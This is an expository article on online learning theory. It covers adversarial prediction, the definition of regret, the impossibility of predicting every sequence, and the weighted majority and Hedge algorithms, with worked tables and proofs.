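# Worst-case prediction and worst-case regret in online learning

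## The prediction game, its adversary, and two ways to score a learner

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies a learner who predicts repeatedly and finds out the right answer after each prediction. Weather forecasters and spam filters work this way. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, name recommendation systems and the continual learning of modern AI models among the applications. Researchers in the field assume unusually little about the world. Many of their results hold wherever the answers come from, even if an opponent picks them to make the learner fail.

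With so little assumed, "doing well" needs a careful definition. One way to score a learner is to count its mistakes. Another is to subtract from that count the mistakes made by the best predictor in some fixed group, which gives the learner's regret. Fairly simple algorithms can keep regret low on every possible sequence of answers, although no learner can keep its mistakes low on all of them. Much of the theory concerns this difference, which also raises the practical question of how far low regret should reassure people affected by the mistakes.

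### One round of the game

The game runs for T rounds, and each round has the same four steps.

1. The learner sees an input: this morning's barometer reading, say, or a list of horses. In many versions it also sees what a number of other predictors recommend.
2. The learner commits to a prediction or an action.
3. The true outcome comes out.
4. The learner pays a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the prediction fitted the outcome.

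If the learner must guess a bit by answering 0 or 1, its loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If it may instead answer with a probability p that the bit will be 1, its loss is |p − y|, where y is the true bit. This equals its chance of a mistake if it guesses 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

Theorists call whatever produces the outcomes the adversary, because they require a guarantee to hold even if the outcomes are chosen to make the learner fail. Such a guarantee also holds when the source isn't trying to defeat the learner, as with rain, a drifting market or a fair coin.

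Published versions of the protocol differ on when the adversary moves. In *On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (1998), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi have the learner announce its probability before the environment picks the bit. In their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), the environment picks the outcome at the start of the round and hides it. The order makes no difference for a learner that uses no randomness, since an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out the next prediction. If the learner flips coins, the adversary may know the probabilities but must choose the outcome without knowing how the coin will land. When every prediction must be 0 or 1, low regret on every sequence is possible only because the adversary doesn't know the result of the flip.

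Adversaries also differ in whether they react to the learner. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first round. An adaptive adversary chooses each outcome based on what the learner has done so far. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider the oblivious model realistic for predicting the weather or the bits of a speech signal, because the forecasts don't affect later outcomes. They consider it unreasonable for games in which other players respond to the learner, including the stock market.

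### Scoring without a distribution

Most introductions to machine learning teach the batch setting instead, where the learner receives all its examples at once. These examples and the cases it will face later are assumed to come from one fixed probability distribution. A learner can then be judged by its risk, which is its expected loss on a fresh draw from that distribution. Past data can stand in for future data because both come from the same source. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that without the distribution, risk is undefined.

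Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use a basketball player's free throws to separate the two ingredients. Anyone can compute the share of throws the player has made so far. The belief that this share helps predict the next throw is separate, and no statistic of the past throws can settle whether it is true. The guarantees of online learning concern the sequence that occurred, so they hold whether the belief is true or false, but they give no reason to expect the next throw in particular to go as predicted.

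So theorists replaced risk with comparison. They fix a comparison class, a set of predictors, and call each of its members an expert. An expert can be a person, a trained model, or a rule as crude as "always answer 0". Add up the learner's losses over all T rounds to get its total loss, do the same for every expert on the same outcomes, and subtract:

regret = (total loss of the learner) − (total loss of the best expert in hindsight)

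If xₜ is the input, pₜ the learner's prediction, yₜ the outcome, ℓ the loss and h an expert, then regret = Σ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − min over h of Σ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ), where both sums run over the T rounds. The learner has to compete with the best expert, even though nobody knows which one that is until the last round is over. The comparison is easier for the learner because it is with a single expert, fixed for all T rounds. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means that the learner's excess loss per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

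A regret guarantee must hold for every sequence. The designer first chooses an algorithm, and the adversary, who knows the algorithm, then chooses the sequence that gives it the most regret. The bound must hold even for that sequence. It does not average over sequences or exclude unlikely ones. The minimax value of the game is the lowest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve.

Wu and colleagues object that real environments usually fall between this extreme and the batch setting, and they analyse mixtures, such as inputs from an unknown random process with labels from an adversary. They are right that worst-case bounds can be pessimistic for such environments, but the bounds still hold there, because anything true of every sequence is also true of the sequences a random process generates.

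Adaptive adversaries raise a subtler difficulty, although they add little to the regret bound for some randomised learners. Suppose a learner's probabilities depend only on past outcomes, not on its own past coin flips, and its expected regret against every oblivious adversary is at most B. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its actual regret over T rounds against any adaptive adversary is below B + √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 48.

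Regret is harder to interpret when the adversary is adaptive. Both totals in its definition use the outcomes that actually occurred, which the adversary chose in response to the learner. If the learner had followed the best expert from the start, the adversary might have chosen different outcomes, and the expert's total on the realised sequence doesn't show what those would have been. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduced a different measure, policy regret, for this situation. When outcomes don't depend on the forecasts, as with weather, ordinary regret does measure how much better the learner would have done by following the best expert.

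### Betting on horses one knows nothing about

Jacob Steinhardt's 2014 essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives the example of a person who knows nothing about horses but bets on races. Before each race, this person sees how other people bet, then places a bet, and then sees which horse wins. No method can guarantee good bets if none of the other bettors knows anything about horses either. But one method does guarantee that, after enough races, the person's average result will be close to that of the best of the other bettors. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the races relate to one another or how the other bettors' errors correlate.

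If every race has ten runners and all the advisers pick at random, the best adviser will probably lose about nine bets in ten, and the method will do about as badly, with very little regret. If an insider who picks the winner seven times in ten joins them, the same method will end up close to seven in ten, even though it isn't told which adviser is the insider. In Steinhardt's general form, the assumption is that at least one predictor in the class has a small error, and the guarantee is that the learner's error is at most slightly larger.

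He adds that this works after "a relatively small number of races" even with a billion other people to watch. The standard bound on expected regret with N experts over T races is √((T/2) ln N), and the natural logarithm of a billion is only about 21. Over 1,000 races the bound is therefore about 102, which averages to a tenth of the maximum loss per race. Reducing that average to a hundredth takes roughly 100,000 races. The number of experts hardly affects the bound, but the guarantee is weak for a gambler who bets for only one season.

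In *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, a blogger replied to Steinhardt that working out how to act against an omniscient adversary belongs to game theory and has no place in a defence of statistics. The blogger is largely right about the origins of the problem, but this does not affect the guarantee.

The earliest results came from the study of repeated games. In 1956 David Blackwell published his approachability theorem, on games whose payoffs are vectors, from which one can derive a strategy whose regret per round vanishes. James Hannan constructed a randomised strategy with the same property in 1957. In 1965 Thomas Cover studied guessing bits with two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and showed that the minimax value is close to 0.4√T when T is large. Information theorists, among them Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel, reached related results by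 studying how well one can compress a data sequence without a model of its source. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, De Santis, Markowski and Wegman, Littlestone and Warmuth, and Vovk recast the problem as prediction with expert advice, which introduced the vocabulary of experts. The newer bounds were also much better for large classes, because they grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions, while Hannan's grew in proportion to the number of actions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, who trace this history, remark that researchers in the various fields found some of the main principles independently and had trouble reading one another's work until the mid-1990s.

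### Eight rounds, scored by hand

This example compares Cover's two experts with a learner that predicts 0 first and then always repeats the previous bit. A cross marks a mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Learner | 0 ✗ | 1 | 1 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 1 | 1 | 1 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 5 |
| Expert "always 0" | 0 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 0 | 0 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 0 | 0 ✗ | 6 |
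| Expert "always 1" | 1 | 1 | 1 ✗ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 ✗ | 1 | 2 |
| Regret | | | | | | | | | 5 − 2 = 3 |

A regret of 3 is poor for so short a game. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 1998 paper gives an exact formula for the minimax value with these experts, which is the expected distance between T/2 and the number of heads in T fair coin flips. For eight rounds, the value is about 1.09. An optimal learner that can answer with probabilities would keep its expected regret at or below that figure on all 256 possible sequences. For 100 rounds, the paper shows that some learner makes at most 5 more mistakes than the better expert on every sequence, and that every learner makes at least 3 more on some sequence.

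If the outcomes are instead 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0, the same learner errs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is half the time and no better than chance. But each expert also errs four times, so the regret is zero. If the outcomes are 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, the learner makes one mistake, in round 5, and each expert makes four, so the regret is −3. Regret can be negative because the experts never change their answer, and a learner that switches at the right moment can beat both.

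Perdomo and Recht derive the repeating rule as a near-optimal strategy for a different test, in which the score is the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome. The rule's gap is at most 1/T on any sequence. In the table, its predictions average 5/8 and the outcomes average 6/8, a gap of exactly 1/8. On the sequence 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, the two averages are equal, so the rule gets a perfect score on this test even though it is wrong in all eight rounds and has a regret of 4.

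Low error with high regret is easier to see in a longer game. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds a learner makes 50 mistakes while one of its experts makes none. The learner is right 95 per cent of the time, and its regret is 50. In a second game of the same length, a learner makes 500 mistakes and its best expert makes 490, for a regret of 10. The second learner is wrong half the time, yet its regret is one-fifth of the first learner's. Losses are never negative, so regret cannot exceed total loss, and a learner with few errors therefore also has limited regret. Low regret does not limit errors in the same way, since a learner with a regret of 10 could have made anywhere from 10 to 1,000 mistakes. Someone who relies on the predictions would prefer the learner that made 50 mistakes. Regret is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether a better algorithm could have got more out of the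 same experts, because it shows that following the best single expert would have saved 50 mistakes in the first game and only 10 in the second.

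## Why no learner predicts well on every sequence

If the outcomes can be any sequence of bits, no algorithm can guarantee few mistakes. The best possible guarantee is an expected error rate of one half, which a learner can achieve by guessing each bit with a fair coin toss.

### Playing the opposite bit

If a learner uses no randomness, its algorithm alone determines its prediction in round 1, so the adversary can work out that prediction and make the first outcome the other bit. The prediction in round 2 depends only on that outcome, so the adversary can do the same again. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes. Wu and colleagues credit this result to Cover's work of 1965. The adversary doesn't have to watch the game, because it can run a copy of the algorithm beforehand and write down the whole sequence.

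For the learner that predicts 0 and then repeats the previous bit, this procedure produces 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, the sequence on which that learner was wrong in all eight rounds. It produces the same sequence for a learner that predicts the more common bit so far, or 0 if there is a tie. For a learner that always predicts 0, it produces all ones.

Any learner gets every prediction wrong on only a few sequences, but it also predicts well on only a few. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who guesses on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. A deterministic algorithm specifies a guess for each of the seven possible records of earlier mornings, including the empty record before the first, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes on one history, one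 mistake on three histories, two mistakes on three histories and three mistakes on one history.

The same counting argument works for any number of rounds. Once the algorithm is fixed, the list of rounds in which it errs determines the whole sequence of outcomes, so each list belongs to exactly one sequence. Over 100 rounds, any deterministic learner, from "always 0" to the most elaborate algorithm, is right at least 90 times on about 1.5 in 10¹⁷ of the possible sequences.

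### Averaging over all the sequences

A learner that flips coins need not be wrong in every round, because the adversary has to choose each outcome without knowing how the coin will land. Adding up the learner's expected mistakes over all 2ᵀ sequences shows how much this helps.

Fix the outcomes of the first t − 1 rounds, and let p be the probability that the learner then predicts 1. If the next outcome is 0, the learner errs with probability p. If it is 1, the learner errs with probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 whatever p is, so their average is 1/2. Half of the sequences that begin with the given outcomes continue with 0 and half with 1, so round t contributes exactly 1/2 to the average. Over T rounds:

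(1/2ᵀ) Σ (expected mistakes on y) = T/2, where the sum runs over all sequences y of T bits.

Averaged over all binary sequences of length T, any learner's expected number of mistakes is T/2, however it uses randomness. So every learner has at least T/2 expected mistakes on some sequence. A learner that flips a fair coin in every round has exactly T/2 expected mistakes on every sequence. The minimax value of the game, when the score is the number of mistakes, is therefore T/2.

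### Why the best worst case rules out learning

A learner that achieves this value has a loss of at most T/2 on every sequence. Its average loss over all sequences is exactly T/2, so its loss must be exactly T/2 on each one, including the all-zeros sequence, the alternating sequence, and every other sequence with an obvious pattern.

A learner with the best possible worst case must predict 0 and 1 with equal probability in every round. Such a learner makes T/2 mistakes in expectation on every sequence. If two sequences differ only in the last bit, its expected mistakes over the first T − 1 rounds are also the same for both, so it must be equally likely to err on a final 0 and a final 1, which means giving each a probability of one half. With that round removed, the same argument applies to the one before it, and so on back to the first. Even after 999,999 zeros in a row, the learner gives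 another zero a probability of one half. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) also shows that, without assumptions about the data or the comparison class, the best one can do is to predict equal probabilities in every round and disregard the data.

A learner with a slightly higher worst case than the coin-flipper can make far fewer mistakes on some sequences. Over 100 rounds, the optimal learner for the two experts "always 0" and "always 1" has a regret of at most about 4. The better expert never makes more than 50 mistakes, so the learner's expected mistakes never exceed about 54. On the all-zeros sequence they are about 4, compared with 50 for the coin-flipper. The learner's average over all sequences is still 50, because small losses on the many nearly balanced sequences offset its gains on lopsided ones. Cover worked out in 1965 which trade-offs of this kind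 are possible, and *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) extends his result to other prediction problems.

### The same result for logarithmic loss

Unlike a count of mistakes, logarithmic loss depends on how confident the learner was. If the learner gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −ln q. The loss is about 0.11 if q is 0.9, about 2.3 if q is 0.1, and infinite if q is zero, so it is not limited to the range from 0 to 1.

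In each round, the learner assigns a probability of 1/2 or less to at least one of the two bits. The adversary picks that bit, so the learner's loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. A learner that always predicts 1/2 loses exactly ln 2 per round on every sequence, so the minimax value over T rounds is T ln 2.

Here the learner announces probabilities and its loss is computed from them, so the adversary doesn't need to hide anything or guess at coin flips. The product of the probabilities that the learner gave to the successive outcomes is the probability it gave to the entire sequence, and its total loss is minus the logarithm of that product. The probabilities of all 2ᵀ sequences add up to 1, so at least one sequence has probability 2⁻ᵀ or less, and the learner's loss on it is at least T ln 2. Information theorists interpret this loss as the length of a code, and the same argument shows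 that no lossless compression scheme can shorten every file of T bits.

Averaged over all sequences, every learner makes the same number of mistakes, but under logarithmic loss any departure from equal probabilities raises the average loss. For example, a learner that always gives 0 a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on a zero and 2.3 on a one. These average to about 1.2, well above the 0.693 from equal probabilities.

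### What the proof assumes

The learner must predict before it sees the outcome, because otherwise it could copy the answer. An adversary that saw the learner's random choice in each round before choosing the outcome could force T mistakes on a randomised learner, just as it can on a deterministic one. Wu and colleagues therefore prove their regret bound for randomised learners assuming that the outcomes are independent of the learner's internal randomness.

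The proof also allows any sequence of outcomes. Suppose instead that one of 1,000 experts never makes a mistake, although the learner doesn't know which. In each round, the learner can take a majority vote among the experts with a clean record. Every time the vote is wrong, at least half of those experts drop out, so the learner makes at most 9 mistakes however long the game lasts. A learner that follows a single expert with a clean record uses the same assumption, but it can make as many as 999 mistakes, because each expert it picks may be about to err.

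Random outcomes alone do not make good prediction possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if an adversary draws the correct action at random in each round, the learner can do no better than guess. They add that sublinear regret becomes possible if the comparison class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some expert is always right. That condition restricts the experts but not the outcomes, so if the outcomes are coin flips, the learner can satisfy the regret bound and still be wrong half the time.

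The learner must also choose either 0 or 1. If it could abstain or answer "0 or 1", it could avoid ever being wrong, but such answers are useful only if it doesn't give them too often.

Finally, the score counts a learner's mistakes without comparing them to another predictor's. If the score were regret, the coin-flipper would no longer be the best choice, since on 100 zeros its expected regret against "always 0" is 50. A deterministic learner that must answer 0 or 1 can't keep its regret low either, because the adversary can make it err in all 100 rounds, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" errs in at most 50.

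### Sequences that a computer can generate

Most long sequences of bits have no pattern that anyone could find, so it may seem unfair to count a learner's failures on them. We can restrict the test to sequences that some computer program can generate. This excludes no finite sequence, because a program can contain the whole list, so the restriction only matters for infinite sequences. The question is then whether one algorithm can learn to predict every computable infinite sequence.

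In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no predictor can be universal. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates his argument as a conflict between two conditions. A universal predictor should eventually predict well on every computable sequence, and it should itself be computable. But for any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it. Starting from the empty history, we repeatedly run the predictor on the bits so far and append a bit to which it gives probability at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it, and its logarithmic loss grows without limit.

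Another predictor can easily learn that sequence, since a program exists that generates it. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything the first can "and more besides". One such machine predicts the troublesome sequence until an observed bit differs from it, then switches to the original machine. Every other sequence eventually differs from the troublesome one, so the new machine can still learn everything the original could, but it also fails on some sequence.

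Belot also compares how many infinite sequences a method can and cannot learn, without requiring anything to be computable. If a method is right in every round from some point onwards, then the method and the bits before that point determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of bits, so a method can learn only countably many sequences in this sense and fails on uncountably many.

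Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, combines an enormous class of predictors in a weighted mixture that learns every computable sequence. But no program can compute the mixture's predictions. A program could approximate them and stop after a while, but as Sterkenburg notes, a computable rule for when to stop turns the approximation into a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it too.

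It might be enough to predict all the simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes it. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. He shows that for every number n, there is a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts from one whose output matches the data so far. To avoid waiting for programs that will never print another bit, the predictor needs to store the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, which makes its own complexity roughly n.

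A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, a short program can generate a sequence the predictor fails to learn, by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each bit it predicts. This program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor were much simpler than n, the sequence would have complexity below n, and the predictor would fail to learn it. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complicated the beginning.

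Legg derives a further limit from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Every consistent formal system rich enough to state the question has a complexity threshold. For any level above it, some predictors learn all sequences up to that level, but nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor does. Legg estimates that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system.

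### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorem

Writers often explain the impossibility of universal learning with David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s. The theorem concerns the batch setting, in which an algorithm receives some labelled examples and has to label the cases it hasn't seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) summarises the result that, averaged uniformly over all possible problems, every algorithm performs equally well on the unseen cases. If two cases with binary labels remain, there are four ways to label them, and any pair of guesses is entirely right for one, half right for two and entirely wrong for one.

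The averaging argument for bits uses the same arithmetic as the no-free-lunch theorem, but only to prove that a bad sequence exists, not to show how often bad sequences occur. The no-free-lunch theorem is about the average itself, so its practical meaning depends on whether a uniform average is sensible. "Always 0" and the coin-flipper tie on a uniform average of mistakes, but in the worst case "always 0" makes T mistakes and the coin-flipper is expected to make T/2.

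Researchers commonly choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from its training and keeping the best. Wolpert concludes from his theorem that keeping the worst would do equally well, averaged uniformly over all possible problems. He uses the uniform distribution to compare algorithms and doesn't claim that real problems follow it. But he thinks that anyone who prefers cross-validation is relying on an assumption about which problems occur, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down.

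Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that using a uniform distribution over problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because under it both labels of an unseen case remain equally likely however many examples one has seen. They argue that Wolpert needs to justify giving this distribution any special status, and that he hasn't. This seems right, and it makes the claim that all algorithms are equivalent much less worrying. They still accept the weaker claim, which needs no distribution, that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. The opposite-bit sequence is one such situation, since an algorithm with that sequence built in predicts it perfectly.

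### Nature is not an adversary

When a fair coin determines each of T outcomes, every learner's expected number of mistakes is T/2. The T/2 bound therefore doesn't depend on an opponent choosing outcomes to make the learner fail.

The objection is stronger against the coin-flipping strategy. Hardly anyone faces a sequence as patternless as fair coin flips, and a forecaster who ignored the data to guard against one would lose useful information. Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai (1998) make the fairly mild assumption that the bits come from a stationary and ergodic process, which roughly means that its statistical regularities don't change over time and that one long run reveals them. They show that the error rate of a single randomised procedure then converges, with probability 1, to the lowest possible for that process. That rate is 10 per cent for a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, and 50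 per cent for a fair coin.

But the data can't establish that the assumption will continue to hold. After 1,000 rounds without a mistake, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ continuations over the next 1,000 rounds are still logically possible, including the one on which a deterministic learner errs every time. Physics or long experience with similar series may give a forecaster excellent reasons to disregard that continuation, but the guarantee of few mistakes then depends on those reasons being right.

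Assuming that nature is computable is of limited help. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature isn't bound by the computational limits of statisticians. Even if it is, the sequence that defeats a predictor takes hardly more computation than the predictor itself, because the only extra step is inverting each predicted bit. Legg describes a simple predictor that eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit a program can output in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That covers any sequence a real machine could keep producing. But after 50 bits the predictor has to run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps for a single prediction.

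Some learners do face an opponent. A spammer with a copy of a deterministic filter can test messages in advance and send only the ones the filter would wrongly let through.

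## How a learner keeps its regret low on every sequence

To keep its regret low, a learner has to find out during the game which experts to follow, without losing much in the meantime. The standard method gives each expert a numerical weight and lowers it when the expert does badly. The crudest version is a majority vote among the experts that have made no mistakes so far. This vote makes at most 9 mistakes when one of 1,000 experts is perfect.

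### From a majority vote to weights

Theorists call this vote the halving algorithm. Each mistake at least halves the number of experts left, and the perfect expert always remains, so a learner that starts with N experts makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With a billion experts, it makes at most 29 mistakes.

The algorithm can fail if no expert is perfect, because it permanently drops even an excellent expert after one mistake and may eventually have none left. It could then restore all the experts and start again. With 1,000 experts, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes in each pass, and every expert errs at least once before a pass ends. If the best expert makes 50 mistakes, the learner therefore completes at most 50 passes and makes at most 50 × 10 + 9 = 509 mistakes.

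The weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth does better by keeping every expert and lowering the weights of those that err. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, every expert starts with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights of the experts predicting each bit and predicts the bit with the larger total. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies the weight of every expert that erred by 1 − η, where the designer chooses η between 0 and 1/2.

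The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. When the learner errs, at least half of the weight belongs to experts that erred too, so the total shrinks to at most 1 − η/2 of what it was. If the best expert makes M mistakes, its own weight ends at (1 − η)ᴹ, and the total can't be smaller than that. Comparing the two gives

mistakes of the learner ≤ 2(1 + η)M + (2 ln N)/η.

With 1,000 experts, M = 50 and the best choice of η, which is about 0.37, the learner makes at most 174 mistakes. That limit is far below 509 but more than three times the best expert's 50 mistakes. Making η smaller does not remove the factor of 2 in front of M.

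### Why the learner has to randomise

No deterministic learner that must answer 0 or 1 can remove that factor. With the experts "always 0" and "always 1", an adversary that always plays the opposite of the learner's answer forces a regret of at least T/2, or one half per round.

The weighted vote fails here because even a tiny difference in weight fully determines the prediction. If "always 1" has 51 per cent of the weight, the learner predicts 1 with certainty and makes a full mistake when the outcome is 0. If it instead predicts 1 with probability 0.51, an outcome of 0 adds 0.51 expected mistakes, only 0.01 more than a fair coin toss would. The same outcome is a mistake for "always 1", so it brings the two experts' mistake counts closer together. An adversary that always picks the less likely bit therefore makes both experts err in about half of the rounds, which leaves the learner with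 little regret.

Randomising helps only because the adversary can't see the result of the draw in advance. A Bayesian forecaster who wants as few mistakes as possible would always predict the more probable bit, without randomising. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1993), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, point out that this rule performs badly in the worst case, so their algorithm departs from Bayesian practice at this step.

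### Hedge, with three experts

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted weighted majority into an algorithm called Hedge. In their opening example, a gambler divides each stake among his friends according to how well their bets have been doing. A learner that can't divide its stake can choose one expert at random instead:

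1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw one expert with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. After the outcome, work out the loss ℓᵢ of every expert i, including those not drawn.
4. Multiply the weight of each expert i by e^(−ηℓᵢ), and return to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate. The higher it is, the faster the probabilities move towards the experts that have done well so far. Step 3 requires the losses of all the experts. When the learner sees only its own loss, a variant called Exp3 estimates the others.

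The table shows three experts, A, B and C, over five rounds. The learning rate is ln 2, or about 0.69, so an expert's weight halves with each mistake it makes. The expected loss in a round is the probability that the learner draws an expert that errs.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Chance of following A, B, C | Experts that err | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | B, C | 0.667 |
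| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 50%, 25%, 25% | B | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1, 1/4, 1/2 | 57%, 14%, 29% | A | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | 40%, 20%, 40% | B, C | 0.600 |
| 5 | 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 | 57%, 14%, 29% | C | 0.286 |

The learner expects to make about 2.37 mistakes. Expert A makes one, and B and C make three each, so the regret is about 1.37. After round 5 the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, so the learner would follow A in the sixth round with probability two-thirds. Keeping the weights spread out helped in round 3, when the only expert with no earlier mistakes erred and a learner following that expert alone would have lost a full point.

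### The proof of Hedge's regret bound

As with weighted majority, the proof compares the total weight with the weight of the best expert. Let W be the total weight before a round and pᵢ the probability of drawing expert i. The update multiplies W by Σ pᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, covers averages of this kind when the losses lie between 0 and 1:

ln Σ pᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ) ≤ −η Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8.

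The sum Σ pᵢℓᵢ on the right is the learner's expected loss in that round. The logarithm of the total weight therefore falls in each round by at least η times this loss, minus a correction of η²/8. The correction is needed because the experts' losses can differ, and its size comes from the bound of 1/4 on the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1.

The total starts at N. If L is the learner's total expected loss, the logarithm of the final total is at most ln N − ηL + η²T/8. If the best expert's total loss is L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), and the total is at least as large as this single weight. So

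−ηL* ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8,

and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The argument holds however the losses arose, so the bound applies to every sequence. In the example with three experts, the bound is about 2.02 and the actual regret is 1.37.

Raising η makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Roughly, the first term is the regret from having to find a good expert among N, and the second is the regret from reacting to meaningless differences between experts. Take the experts "always 0" and "always 1" and the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Before each odd round the two weights are equal, so the learner errs with probability 1/2. Before each even round the learner has just moved towards 1, so it errs with probability about 1/2 + η/4. Over T rounds the learner therefore makes about ηT/8 more expected mistakes than either expert, which matches the second term.

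The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then as low as it can be:

regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

In some games, a bound on regret also limits the loss itself. Suppose the learner plays rock, paper, scissors and counts a tie as half a loss. Its experts are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", whose losses in any round add up to 1.5. At least one therefore has a total loss of no more than half the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the regret bound is about 74, so Hedge's expected loss is at most about 5,074 against any opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, "always paper" has a total loss of about 3,750, and Hedge's expected loss is at most about 74 more. Freund and Schapire prove the general version, in which Hedge's average loss in any repeated game of this type exceeds the loss of optimal play by at most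 an amount that shrinks to zero.

### A billion experts and 10,000 rounds

With a billion experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.129, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by 12 per cent. The bound on regret is then about 322, or 3.2 per cent of the number of rounds. If the best expert is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the learner's expected error rate is at most about 13.2 per cent. The learner's actual number of mistakes depends on its random draws, but with probability 99 per cent it exceeds the expected number by no more than about 152.

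Protecting against imperfect experts leads the learner to make more mistakes when one expert is perfect. Suppose that one of the billion experts never errs and the others guess at random. At this learning rate, the perfect expert takes about 330 rounds to acquire half of the total weight, and the learner makes about 166 mistakes in expectation, whereas halving makes at most 29.

A designer who expects one of the experts to do very well can reduce the regret by choosing a higher learning rate. Freund and Schapire show that if the best expert's total loss is at most K, and the designer knows K in advance, a suitable rate keeps the regret below √(2K ln N) + ln N. With a billion experts and K = 100, this bound is about 85, however many rounds there are. If K is unknown, the learner can guess a value, then double the guess and start again each time the best expert's loss exceeds it. Cesa-Bianchi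 and colleagues prove that this increases the bound by only a small constant factor.

### Why no learner can do much better

Most of the 322 is unavoidable. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides each expert's loss in each round. Every expert and any learner will then be wrong in half of the 10,000 rounds on average. But regret is measured against the best expert in hindsight, and the luckiest of a billion experts will make only about 4,700 mistakes. The learner's expected regret is therefore about 300. Since this is an average over all possible tables of losses, at least one table must give the learner a regret at least that large.

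So no learner can guarantee much less than 300 in this game, and Hedge guarantees 322. The two figures get proportionally closer as the game grows. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that the ratio of the expected regret from coin-flip losses to √((T ln N)/2) goes to 1 as N and T go to infinity. The textbook calls such a close match between upper and lower bounds extremely rare.

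A limit doesn't determine the regret in any particular finite game. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves an explicit lower bound for games with T ≥ 7 rounds and at most e^(T/3) experts. The bound has the correct limit but is loose at moderate sizes. For a billion experts and 10,000 rounds, it gives only about 60, so the figure of 300 relies on the usual bell-curve approximation of coin-toss totals.

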